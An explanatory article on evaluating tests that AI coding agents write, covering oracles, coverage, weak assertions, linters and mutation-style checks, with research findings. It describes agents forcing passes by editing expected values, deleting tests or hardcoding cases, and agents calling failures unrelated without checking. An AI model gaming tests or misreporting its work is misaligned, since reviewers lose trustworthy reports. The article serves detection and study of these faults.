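# Judging the tests that AI coding agents write and pass: hollow tests, gamed results and inflated coverage

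## What tests, assertions and coverage show

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code base, runs commands and works through a programming task in many steps. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin are well-known examples. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model chooses an action, software executes it, and the outcome goes back to the model, until the task counts as complete. Test results make up a good part of that outcome. Agents write a program and tests for it, run the tests, and finish with a message that they pass, often with a percentage for how much of the code they covered. The value of that message depends on what the tests compare, which a reader can't learn from the word "pass" or the percentage.

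### A test and its oracle

A test is a short piece of code that runs some part of a program to find out whether it behaves as it should. Take a shop that delivers orders of 50 or more free of charge unless they are bulky, and charges 5 for everything else. In the programming language Python the rule looks like this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, bulky):
    if total >= 50 and not bulky:
        return 0
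    return 5
```

Here `total` is the value of the order, and `bulky` is either `True` or `False`. A test calls the function with chosen inputs and compares the result with the fee the shop wants. The comparison is an assertion, a statement that fails the test if its condition is false, such as `assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0`. If the function returns 0, the test continues. If it returns 5, Python raises an error, and the test runner (the program that runs the tests) reports a failure. *How to write and report assertions in tests*, from the manual of pytest, a widely used Python test runner, gives the example of a function that returns 3 and a test that asserts it returns 4. The runner marks the test as failed and prints the returned value.

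A runner of this kind counts a test as passed if it finishes without an error, so a test with no assertions passes by default.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes, usually the test's assertions and expected values. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (things done to the program and things observed in return) to true or false. "Partial" means that it gives no verdict for many sequences. The paper compares a real oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An oracle can have either property without the other, as four small test suites for `delivery_fee` show. Each suite is written as a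 single function to save space, but in a real project each line would often be its own test.

```python
def test_suite_a():
    delivery_fee(60, False)
    delivery_fee(20, False)

def test_suite_b():
    assert delivery_fee(60, False) is not None
    assert delivery_fee(20, False) is not None

def test_suite_c():
    assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(20, False) == 5

def test_suite_d():
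    assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(20, False) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(60, True) == 5
```

Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the two fees, so that the large order is charged 5 for shipping and the small one ships free. Suite A still passes, because it doesn't check the fee. It would fail if somebody misspelled `total` inside the function, because Python would stop with an error. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, which detects only "obvious" faults like a crash. In their terms, suite A's oracle is complete because it never rejects a correct fee, but unsound because it also accepts every incorrect one.

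People wrote tests like this long before language models did. In *Assertion Free Testing*, Fowler (2004) repeats a friend-of-a-friend story about a large consultancy that proudly showed its client passing tests for every public method, though none of the tests contained an assertion.

Suite B adds very little. Python returns the special value `None` when a function ends without a `return` statement, so suite B would fail if somebody deleted the last line of `delivery_fee`. It would still pass if the function returned a fee of minus 1,000, or a word instead of a number.

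Suite C fails on the swapped fees, as it should. For the two orders it tries, its oracle is sound and complete; for every other order it has no verdict. If the programmer writes `total > 50` by mistake, or forgets about bulky orders altogether, suite C passes anyway. Suite D tries an order of exactly 50 and a bulky order of 60, which is where those two slips come to light. (Testers can turn this kind of comparison into a measurement by running a suite against many deliberately broken copies of the program, or mutants.)

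### Line and branch coverage

Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute, measured in lines for line coverage and in the outcomes of each decision for branch coverage. According to the glossary of OpenClover, a Java coverage tool, branch coverage depends on whether the expression in an `if` was both true and false while the tests ran.

Line coverage and branch coverage can differ when an `if` has no `else`. *Branch coverage measurement*, from the manual for coverage.py, the usual Python coverage tool, gives a function that sets `y` to 10 if `x` is true and then returns `y`. A single call with `x` equal to 1 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage shows that the condition was never false. That untested case contains a bug, since `y` has no value when `x` is 0 and the function crashes.

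With branch measurement on, coverage.py reports the percentage of lines and branch destinations, counted together, that were executed. `delivery_fee` has six in total, made up of four lines (Python executes the `def` line when it loads the file) and two branch destinations. The call with `(60, False)` alone executes three lines and takes one branch, which gives 4/6, or 67%. Adding the call with `(20, False)` covers the last line and the other branch, which gives 6/6. All four suites make both calls, so they all reach 100% on this function.

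| Suite | What it asserts | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Result if the two fees are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 100% | 100% | passes |
| B | the answer is not `None` | 100% | 100% | passes |
| C | the correct fee for two orders | 100% | 100% | fails |
| D | the correct fee for four orders | 100% | 100% | fails |

The scores are identical because coverage.py only records which lines Python executes and compares them with the lines that could have run. It ignores the values that the function returns and whether any test checked them. *Flaws in coverage measurement* (Batchelder, 2007), written by the tool's developer, illustrates this with a joke "sort" function that merely reverses its list. Three checks confirm that the result is a list, that it has five items and that the first item is 1. They pass with 100% coverage, even though the list comes out unsorted.

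Branch coverage also treats the condition in `delivery_fee` as one unit, although it has two parts. Suites A to C never try a bulky order, so `not bulky` is never false. For the order of 20, Python doesn't evaluate `bulky` at all, because the first part already decides the result. Google Testing Blog's *TotT* (2008) warns of the same problem in a condition of the form "a or b": once `a` is true, the line counts as covered even though the program has never evaluated `b`. Verifysoft's *Multicondition Coverage Instrumentation* describes a stricter measure, which tracks each atomic part of a condition as well as the whole. By that measure, suites A to C reach three of the four outcomes of the two parts, and suite D reaches all four. This distinguishes C from D but not C from A, and suite D would still reach all four outcomes if its assertions were removed.

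Low coverage is still informative, because tests can't check a line they never run. The Google Testing Blog therefore treats high coverage as necessary but not sufficient for well-tested code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites research in which coverage correlated only weakly with a suite's ability to find faults.

### Pull requests and automated checks

An agent's work usually reaches a shared code base through a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for review before merging. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the information reviewers get includes a line-by-line view of the changes and the results of automated checks such as tests, builds and code scanning. These checks run each time somebody uploads new changes, and the page shows them as pending, passing or failing. A project can make some checks compulsory, and GitHub then blocks the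 merge until they pass.

A reviewer who opens such a page would see all checks green and coverage at 100% with either suite A or suite D. Some of those green checks may come from jobs that never ran. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if the project requires that job.

### Hollow tests, wrong expectations and forced passes

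A hollow test runs code but would still pass if the code's behaviour were wrong. Suites A and B are hollow, but Suite C is only incomplete, since it catches wrong answers for the orders it tests. Banik and colleagues searched for assertion patterns in 86,156 sets of changes to test files, taken from agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. They classed 80.2% as weak-or-none, meaning that the changes contained no assertions or only weak ones, such as bare not-`None` checks. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a change that adds no assertion may belong to a file that already has plenty. In newly created test files, which have no earlier assertions, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

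A test with an exact assertion can still be hollow if it checks the wrong thing. For example, a test might replace `delivery_fee` with a mock (a stand-in that the test programs to return chosen answers), have it return 0, and then assert that the result is 0. The test would pass whatever the real function did. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that when agents change tests, they add mocks more often than other contributors do. A less obvious case is a test of a component that users never reach. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every unsuccessful run and found that in 75.3% of them the agent had either skipped the relevant check of user-facing behaviour or checked a helper, stub or proxy instead. In one example, an internal merge routine could pass its test while the live service kept using the old behaviour.

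Other tests look right but have the wrong expected value. Suppose an agent writes `total > 50`, runs the function on an order of exactly 50, gets 5, and records the result as `assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 5`. The assertion is precise, and the test passes. It isn't hollow, because it would fail if the fees were swapped, but it contradicts the shop's rule. In Barr and colleagues' terms, its oracle is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong fee and rejects the right one. If a programmer later corrects the function, the test will fail and the correction will look like a mistake. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which assertions from language models frequently recorded what a program did, bugs included, rather than what it was supposed to do.

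The remaining problem is that an agent can edit the tests or the code just to force a pass. Suppose the function ignores `bulky`, and suite D fails because a bulky order of 60 ships free. The correct fix is to restore the missing condition. But the agent could instead change the expected value in the test from 5 to 0, delete the test, or change the settings so the test doesn't run. It could also add a line to the function that returns 5 when `total` is 60 and `bulky` is true. Suite D would then pass, but a bulky order of 70 would still ship free.

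These problems need different remedies, and *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes an instruction for agents to address each one. Every assertion should tie a specific input to a specific expected output. The agent should take its expectations from the issue (the written request or bug report) and "never from what the code currently returns". It should not modify existing tests.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

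If one person writes a function and another writes its tests, a misreading of the rule goes unnoticed only if both people make it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a careful reader gets a rule like the shop's wrong one time in ten. Two independent readers would both get it wrong one time in a hundred, and even then they might misread it differently, which could make a test fail. If one person writes both, the same misreading goes into the code and the tests, so the chance that wrong code passes its tests stays at one in ten. An agent that writes code and tests in one session, from one reading of the request, is in the same position as that single author.

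In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that wrote tests, then code, and then revised both for up to ten rounds. They tested it with three language models on 455 functions from eight Python projects, judging the results by the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. When the agent's code failed those tests, it usually still passed the agent's own. The agent's code and tests had become consistent with each other, but both missed something the project required.

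*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that code that passed an agent's own tests was only slightly more likely than average to pass hidden ones. The study had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in successive stages, and it ran hidden tests after each stage without telling the agent the outcome. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The design is hard on the agents because each stage builds on their earlier code, including any undetected errors. After a failed stage, 75.5% of the agents' passing results were false, but even after a successful one the figure was 28.7%.

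The wording of the request also matters. An agent asked to raise coverage to 100% can do it with suite A, whose two lines require no knowledge of the shop's rule. An agent asked to make the tests pass meets the request as worded whether it repairs the function or changes the expected value. Running tests and repairing failures also doesn't draw attention to tests that already pass. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. This is relevant to much real work. In Milanese and colleagues' own comparison of 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part, for changes of equal size within the same project.

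An agent can produce these faults without intending to deceive. It may write Suite A because it treats coverage as the goal, or assert a wrong expected value because it misread a sentence. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed hidden tests even though the agent's own checks exercised every stated criterion and passed. In none of them had a failure in the previous stage affected the result. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or partial implementations for another 24.3%.

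Even an edit that forces a pass can be an honest mistake. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault. Yu and colleagues report that their agent sometimes decided wrongly, changing correct code to fit a mistaken test or discarding a valid test to suit faulty code, though in fewer than 10% of its failed cases. They also found that, with all three models, the agent did better when it could revise its own tests than when the researchers froze them, so a changed test doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Agents' explanations of failing tests call for similar caution. Wang and colleagues counted 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but in only 23 of those had it first run the same test on the original code.

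## Finding missing and trivial assertions by reading the test code

A static checker for tests finds the assertions in the test files and applies rules to them without running any code. It doesn't require a working copy of the program, so reviewers can use it on any pull request and researchers on a hundred thousand of them. Suite A from the previous section would break the simplest rule, that every test must contain an assertion. Suite B satisfies that rule, so catching it requires a rule about what the assertion compares.

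The simplest checkers search the text for words like `assert` or `expect`. Banik and colleagues used text patterns like these, drawn from common test frameworks in several languages. Other checkers first parse the code into a syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together. In the tree for `assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0`, the assertion contains a comparison, with a function call on one side and the number 0 on the other. With the tree, a checker can distinguish an exact comparison from a vague one or detect that an assertion sits inside an `if`, which a text search can do only crudely.

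### A catalogue of hollow tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 rules for spotting weak tests. The benchmark gives a coding agent a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, which is then checked with hidden tests. Another agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote most of those tests by running the original program and turning what it observed into assertions. Some of its tests had no assertions or trivial ones, so the researchers ran a linter (a program that applies static rules) over all of them and had the agent revise whatever the linter flagged. Fourteen of the rules are high severity, meaning that a trivially incorrect program would probably pass a test they flag. Six are medium severity, for tests that are weak but not necessarily empty. The last rule only concerns a missing or very short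 comment.

The tests below apply the main rules to `delivery_fee`. They all pass with the correct function and would still pass if a programmer swapped the two fees.

```python
def test_no_assertion():
    delivery_fee(60, False) == 0
```

This comparison is missing the word `assert`, so Python compares the two values and discards the result. The mistake is easy to miss at a glance. A test whose whole body is `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, also checks nothing, but this is easier to see.

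Ordinary linters can also flag missing assertions. The Jest plugin for ESLint has the rule `expect-expect` for JavaScript, and PMD has `UnitTestShouldIncludeAssert` for Java. Academic tools usually treat a missing assertion as one of many "test smells", design flaws that make tests harder to understand or change. *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages* (2026) cites a count of 22 such tools, which together detect 66 smells. "Assertionless" is one of the few smells on which the largest tools differ, so a project that installs a smell detector should check that it includes this one.

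A total smell count is a poor way to find hollow tests. One common smell, Assertion Roulette, is a group of assertions with no messages to show which one failed. Suite D has this smell because one function contains four such assertions, while suite A doesn't because it has no assertions.

```python
def test_always_true():
    assert True
    assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0 or True
    assert (delivery_fee(60, False) == 0, "large orders ship free")
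```

None of these three assertions can fail. In the last, which is an easy mistake to make, the brackets turn the condition and its message into a pair of values, which Python always treats as true. Python does print a warning about this. A check that only searches for the word `assert` would pass all three lines.

```python
def test_existence_and_type():
    fee = delivery_fee(60, False)
    assert fee is not None
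    assert isinstance(fee, int)
    assert fee >= 0
```

Here the assertions can fail, but only if the function returns something absurd. A fee of 5 or 7,000 passes every assertion. The equivalent in tests of command-line programs is to check only the exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, which is 0 by convention if nothing went wrong. One test in Yang and colleagues' collection requests a program's help text and asserts that the exit code is 0, without checking the text. Their linter also flags tests that check only the length of an output, or that a file exists but not what it contains. It flags any search for a fragment shorter than 15 characters, because short fragments turn up by chance, and tests whose assertions are all negative. An assertion that "error" does not appear in the output passes if the output is empty.

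```python
def test_a_or_b():
    fee = delivery_fee(60, False)
    assert fee == 0 or fee == 5
```

The shop has only two fees and this test accepts either, so it doesn't check whether the code chose the right one. In a real example from the benchmark, a test accepted output that began with either compiler command, gcc or clang, although the original program would print only one of them. An assertion that the exit code is "in" a list of several codes has the same problem. So does an `if` with a different assertion in each branch, which the linter treats as a sign of non-deterministic behaviour (results that may change from one run to the next).

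```python
def test_assertion_in_a_branch():
    fee = delivery_fee(20, False)
    if fee:
        assert fee == 5
```

With the correct function, `fee` is 5, so Python enters the branch and the assertion holds. With the fees swapped, `fee` is 0, which Python treats as false, so it skips the assertion and the test passes despite the fault it was supposed to catch. Loops carry the same risk. If a test asserts something about every item in a list, and a fault leaves the list empty, the assertion never runs. Yang and colleagues give loops medium severity if the test doesn't first check the length of the list.

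This pattern is much older than coding agents. Researchers use the term "rotten green test" for a passing test that contains an assertion that never runs. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that finds such tests in Java projects. In one of its examples, from the data-processing system Apache Flink, the assertions are inside an `if` whose condition is always false. In another, from Alibaba's Sentinel, the assertion depends on a list that is always empty. The tool found 427 rotten green tests, 253 of them in the same category as the Flink example.

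A static rule can only flag a suspected rotten green test, because whether Python or Java enters a branch depends on values that exist only at run time. Developers therefore usually look for rotten green tests by running the tests, according to *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages*.

```python
def test_swallowed_exception():
    try:
        assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0
    except Exception:
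        pass
```

The `except` block catches the error that a failed assertion raises and discards it before it reaches the test runner. The assertion is exact and correct and runs every time, so a checker that looks only at assertions would rate the test highly.

```python
def test_own_reference_file():
    Path("expected.txt").write_text(str(delivery_fee(60, False)))
    assert str(delivery_fee(60, False)) == Path("expected.txt").read_text()
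```

Many projects keep a program's correct output in a reference file, or "golden file", and have tests compare new output with it. The test above writes that file using the function it is about to check, so it compares the function with itself and fails only if two calls in a row give different answers. The linter has related rules for tests whose description mentions a reference file that the code never opens or never compares for equality.

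Yang and colleagues measured the effect by running their tests on a dummy program, which should fail them. Without the extra feedback, the dummy passed 18.5% of tests on average. It passed only 3.7% when the agent received the linter's warnings and the results of running its tests on the original program and the dummy. Four models' solutions also scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the revised tests, though the models' ranking didn't change. Because the agent received both kinds of feedback together, the experiment doesn't show how much the linter helped on its own.

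### Grading assertions as weak or strong

Banik and colleagues read samples of agents' test code and sorted assertions by strength into eight categories. They assigned each change to a test file to one category, based on the assertions it adds. The examples in the table are illustrations in the style of several test frameworks.

| Category | What the change adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | no assertion | `delivery_fee(60, False)` |
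| W2 | only checks that something exists | `assert fee is not None` |
| W3 | only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | `assertTrue(ships_free)` |
| W4 | only checks that the program called a mock | `mailer.assert_called_once()` |
| W5 | only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output | `expect(page).toMatchSnapshot()` |
| S1 | an equality check or other comparison of values | `assert fee == 0` |
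| S2 | a check for an error, a contained item or a type | `assertIn("free", receipt)` |
| S3 | two or more distinct kinds of strong check | `assert fee == 0` and `assertIn("free", receipt)` |

The boundary between weak and strong is debatable. A snapshot can be an extremely detailed check if somebody has verified the stored output, and a mock check may be the right one for code that only sends an email. But counting W4 and W5 as strong changes the weak share by less than one percentage point.

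Other boundary cases matter more. S1 includes any comparison of values, so `assert fee >= 0` would count as strong even though it accepts nearly every wrong fee. A type check also counts as strong, under S2. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classifies Python assertions differently. It puts type checks and containment checks in the weak group, but counts `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong because a function call can contain a specific check. Under Banik and colleagues' definitions, the same assertion is a true-or-false check and therefore weak. Both positions are reasonable, since the assertion's strength depends on what `is_valid` does, and neither tool looks inside it. A percentage of "strong" assertions is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what was counted as strong.

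### What static checks get wrong

Experienced programmers often move repeated checks into a helper function:

```python
def check_fee(total, bulky, expected):
    assert delivery_fee(total, bulky) == expected

def test_large_order():
    check_fee(60, False, 0)
```

The test is as strong as anything in suite C, but its own body contains no assertion, so a checker that reads only test functions will report it as hollow. To avoid this, either the checker has to follow the call to `check_fee`, which is harder if the helper is in another file, or the project has to give the checker a list of its helpers' names. ESLint's `expect-expect` rule has a setting for such a list, but once `check_fee` is on it, the rule will accept tests that call `check_fee` even after somebody deletes the assertion inside it.

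Some tests have no assertion because they only check whether the program crashes. A test might start a web server and shut it down, or feed a file reader thousands of random inputs. Such tests rely on an implicit oracle, and Banik and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out these tests, along with tests that fail when the program takes too long. A static checker can't tell a deliberate crash test from one whose author forgot the assertion. A name like `test_starts_without_error` helps a human reader tell them apart, as does the lack of a return value to check. A crash test makes little sense for `delivery_fee`, whose only purpose is to return a number.

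Rules can also be too strict for a particular program. Yang and colleagues could insist on exact expectations because they had the original program to consult, and they kept only tests that produced the same result on it every time. Ordinary software sometimes has several right answers. For example, a search page may list two equally good results in either order, so an "A or B" assertion is accurate. An agent that has to satisfy the linter might replace that assertion with whichever order the program produced when the agent ran it.

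Errors in the other direction are harder to notice, because the test looks strong:

```python
def test_order():
    order = {"total": 60, "bulky": False}
    delivery_fee(order["total"], order["bulky"])
    assert order["total"] == 60
```

This assertion checks a value for exact equality, so it belongs in category S1. But the value is the test's own input, so the test would pass whatever the fee was. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that the equality check in an S1 patch may not test the right property. No rule in the catalogue above would catch this example. A more elaborate checker could trace whether the asserted value depends on the function's result, but it would still accept an assertion about an irrelevant part of that result, or one with the wrong expected fee.

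An empty result from a linter is therefore weak evidence that the tests are good. A warning is stronger evidence of a problem, at least for the simpler rules. `assert True` checks nothing, and a reviewer should ask why a test discards its own failures before accepting it.

### How common hollow tests are

In Banik and colleagues' study, 80.2% of patches had weak or absent assertions. Each patch combines all the changes that one pull request made to one test file. Another 11.3% of patches added a comparison of values (S1) and 5.7% added several kinds of strong check (S3), which leaves about 2.8% for S2.

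The classifier makes mistakes, but too few to explain the result. Two of the researchers independently labelled 384 patches by hand and reached a kappa of 0.77, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier matched the human labels on 86.7% of the patches, so it got about 51 wrong. Some of those errors must be confusions between two weak categories, which don't change the weak share. Even if every error had put a strong patch among the weak ones, and the same error rate held for the full set, the weak share would still be about 67%.

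A more serious limitation is that the classifier reads only added lines, so a small edit to a file full of exact assertions can be classified as W1. Newly created files avoid this problem, but the share of them rated strong ranges from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also contributed 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure is weighted towards its tests.

The share of patches with strong assertions also varied somewhat by task, from 18.2% when the pull request added a feature to 24.9% when it was mainly about tests and 25.6% when it fixed a bug. The data end in July 2025, so they don't cover later agents. People also edit test files without adding assertions, and the study has no human comparison group to show whether 80.2% is high or ordinary.

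Milanese and colleagues do have a human baseline. Their merged pull requests from January 2025 to April 2026 include 18,375 with signs of a coding agent and 95,759 without. They examined about 397,000 Java test methods added in those pull requests. They counted a method as having an oracle if its own body contains an assertion, a check on a mock or a declaration that it expects an error. By that definition, 6.4% of the tests added with agents had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of the tests that people added.

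The researchers estimate that the odds of a test having an oracle are 1.71 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.29 to 2.26. The odds are the share of tests with an oracle divided by the share without one. The raw percentages give odds of 14.6 (93.6/6.4) for agents and 8.4 (89.4/10.6) for people, a ratio of about 1.73. The published 1.71 comes from a statistical model that compares tests of equal length within the same project. The difference is hard to see in everyday work, because for a typical pull request in a typical project, the model predicts an oracle in 99.77% of agents' tests and 99.60% of people's. Tests without oracles are concentrated in a small number of pull requests that each contain many.

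Helper functions might explain some or all of the agents' advantage. Milanese and colleagues didn't count assertions inside helpers, and human tests called helpers more often (24.8% against 20.6%). That difference of 4.2 percentage points is the same size as the gap in missing oracles. For helpers to explain the whole advantage, nearly all of the extra helper calls would have to be in tests whose only assertions are inside the helper, which seems unlikely but possible. It is safer to conclude only that agents' tests in these projects were no more likely than people's to lack a check.

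This is compatible with Banik and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Milanese and colleagues count a new Java test that only asserts that a result isn't null as having an oracle, while Banik and colleagues classify it as weak. The Java study also includes only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have rejected or repaired some of the hollow tests.

Jhanglani and colleagues come closest to asking both questions. They graded the strength of assertions in whole Python files by agents and by people. Of the assertions that their tool could classify, 88.1% were strong in the human files and 85.4% in a random sample of the agents' files. But the tool recognised assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human files (6.9%) and 29,353 of 179,732 agent files (16.3%). It looks for calls such as `assertTrue(...)`, from Python's built-in test framework, while tests written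 for pytest normally use a bare `assert`. The researchers concede that this invalidates a direct comparison.

The same flaw undermines their finding that agents use more "unknown" assertions (11.6% against 1.5%). They suggest that agents invent or misspell assertion names, but their "unknown" group also includes bare `assert` statements and projects' own helpers, which are valid. Their count of boundary inputs depends less on how the assertions are written. Agents' tests used zero as an input more often (27.7% against 11.2%), and `None` too (13.4% against 8.3%). But the tool detects such values only when they appear literally in a call, and an unusual input adds nothing if the test doesn't check the result.

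| | Banik and colleagues | Jhanglani and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code examined | lines added to test files | whole test files | whole test methods, if new |
| Languages | many | Python | Java |
| Human baseline | none | yes, pooled across projects | yes, within each project |
| What the study counts | patches with strong assertions | strong share of recognised assertions | tests with any explicit check |
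| Agents | 19.8% | 85.4% | 93.6% |
| People | not measured | 88.1% | 89.4% |

The row on baselines matters because agents and people don't work on the same mix of projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict project has strong assertions in 80% of people's tests and 85% of agents' tests, and a careless project has them in 20% and 30%. Agents do better in both projects, but if each group writes 1,000 tests, with 900 of the people's in the strict project and 900 of the agents' in the careless one, the pooled figures are 74% for people and 35.5% for agents. Pooling the two projects would make a difference in project standards look like a difference between agents and people.

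Milanese and colleagues found a milder version of this. Pooled across projects, agents and people changed test code about equally often, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. For changes of equal size in a typical project, their statistical model estimated 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for people. This gap is wider than in the pooled data because agents were most active in projects that test less. Pooling made little difference for missing oracles, where the raw and modelled odds ratios are almost the same. Banik and colleagues found a similar reversal in merge rates. Pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion were merged less often than weak ones (59.7% against 72.6%), but they were also much larger. After adjustment for size, agent and other factors, their odds of merging were 1.28 times as high.

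Changes to existing tests are worth checking separately because an agent can make a good test hollow by removing its assertions. Milanese and colleagues found that 458 (0.79%) of the test methods that agents modified lost their last explicit check, compared with 1,658 (0.49%) of those that people modified. These averages are misleading because the cases were concentrated in certain projects. Agents removed the last check less often than people did in most projects, but more often in an estimated 22%, and far more often in a few of those. Some of the assertions may have been harmlessly moved into helpers, which the researchers didn't inspect. A static checker can find every such case by comparing the test before and after the change, and a person can then look for the missing assertion.

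## Running the tests against deliberately broken code

The most direct way to find out whether a test would catch wrong code is to break the code and run the test. The previous section's `test_order` checks only its own input, so it passes on any broken version of `delivery_fee` that doesn't crash. Running it on one such version is enough to raise suspicion.

A tester can break the code by undoing its latest change, by emptying whole functions, or by making many small edits one at a time. The number of extra test runs rises in that order, from one to thousands. All three methods start with tests that pass on the current code, so they measure how well the tests detect changes to its current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

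### Undoing the production change

An agent's pull request often contains a change to the program and new tests for that change. If the tests check what changed, at least one of them should fail on the old program. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests*, applies this revert check to one test at a time:

1. Go to the commit (the saved set of changes) that introduced the test, and run the test. If it already fails, leave it out, because the cause is probably the test environment.
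2. Restore the previous version of every production file that the commit changed, but keep the new test.
3. Run the test again. If it fails, count it as "effective".
4. If it passes, use a coverage tool to see whether it executed any code affected by the revert. Count it as "survived" if it did and "unreached" if it didn't.
5. Put the new production files back.

The effective rate is the number of effective tests divided by the number scored. Leith scored 350 tests for pandas, a Python data-analysis library whose tests were mostly written by people. Of these, 334 were effective, 11 survived and 5 were unreached, so the effective rate was 95.4%.

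Suppose `delivery_fee` used to ignore `bulky`, and an agent has just added `and not bulky`. Only suite D fails on the old code, so suites A, B and C don't test the change.

If each line of suite D were a separate test, only the one with the bulky order would fail, for an effective rate of 25%. The other three are good tests of behaviour that the change didn't touch. False alarms are common when the check judges tests individually. Leith inspected 38 tests that the check had flagged in three projects and found no real defect in 22. For a pull request, it makes more sense to require that at least one new test fails on the old code, and to read the others before criticising them. Even that requirement doesn't suit a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, so its tests should pass both before and after.

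The check can also give false reassurance, especially with new code. If `delivery_fee` didn't exist before the pull request, undoing the change removes it, and even suite A fails because Python can't find the function. The same happens if the old function accepted only `total`, because Python rejects a call with two arguments. In one of Leith's projects, a separate review of test design found seven defective tests. The revert check had rated five of them effective, three of those only because the code they called was new. A reviewer should therefore look at why the test failed, since a failed assertion is evidence that the test checks something, but a missing function or a rejected argument is not.

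An assertion that fails on the old code shows only that the test can distinguish the new behaviour from that one old behaviour. For example, `assert delivery_fee(60, True) != 0` correctly fails on the old code, but it would pass if the new code returned a fee of 7,000.

When a test really misses a code change, it is often because the old and new code give the same result for the test's input. One commit in Leith's sample replaced a broad rule for recognising a data structure with a more precise one. The test's example fit both rules, so the test passed with either version. Other tests run the program in a way that bypasses the changed code.

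### Replacing function bodies with stubs

A stub replaces a function's body with code that does nothing. The function keeps its name and arguments, so stubbing also works on new code, where the revert check provides little information.

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, use stubs to calculate a vacuous-test rate. They first run the tests on the original program and call the set that passes A. They then replace the function bodies with stubs and run those tests again. The tests that now fail, hang or crash form the set Sens, short for "sensitive". The rate is the share of A that isn't in Sens:

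vacuous-test rate = |A \ Sens| / |A|

The bars stand for the number of tests in a set, and the backslash means "without". If 40 tests pass on the original program and 34 of them fail on the stubs, the rate is (40 − 34)/40, or 15%.

The result depends heavily on what the stub does. The table gives the vacuous tests in each suite for several stubs of `delivery_fee`, counting each line of a suite as a separate test.

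| Stub body | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C | Suite D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return None` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| `return 0` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| raise an error | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| `return 0`, then `return 1`, counting only tests that pass on both | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

With `return None`, suite B gets a perfect result, because `None` is the one value it rejects. With `return 0`, all of suite B's tests pass and count as vacuous, but so do the tests in suites C and D that correctly expect a fee of 0. Nothing is wrong with those tests, since any test that makes one call and expects one value will pass on a stub that returns that value. A stub that raises an error is the least useful, because every test that calls the function fails, including those with no assertions.

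Using two different return values solves the problem here. A test that expects 0 fails when the stub returns 1, while suites A and B pass with both values.

Pasternak and colleagues use `return None` for their Python stubs, while their C++ and Rust stubs are empty, raise an error or return a default value. Differences in vacuous-test rate between languages could therefore come partly from the stubs. Even in Python, `return None` can make a hollow test look sensitive. Suppose the stubbed function calculates a fee, and a test runs a checkout function that adds the fee to the order total. Adding `None` to a number raises an error, so the test fails even though it checks nothing.

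The idea of emptying functions comes from research on "pseudo-tested" methods (a method is a function that belongs to a class). Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) introduced the term in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* for a method that the tests execute but whose entire logic can be removed without any test failing. Their example is a calculator that starts at 0, with one method that adds a number and another that reports whether the total is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even, which executes every method, statement and branch. But if the adding method is empty, the total stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

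That test isn't vacuous, because it fails if the even-number method returns `None`. The vacuous-test rate counts tests that detect no broken code, so it can be zero even when the list of pseudo-tested methods includes code that could be removed without any test failing.

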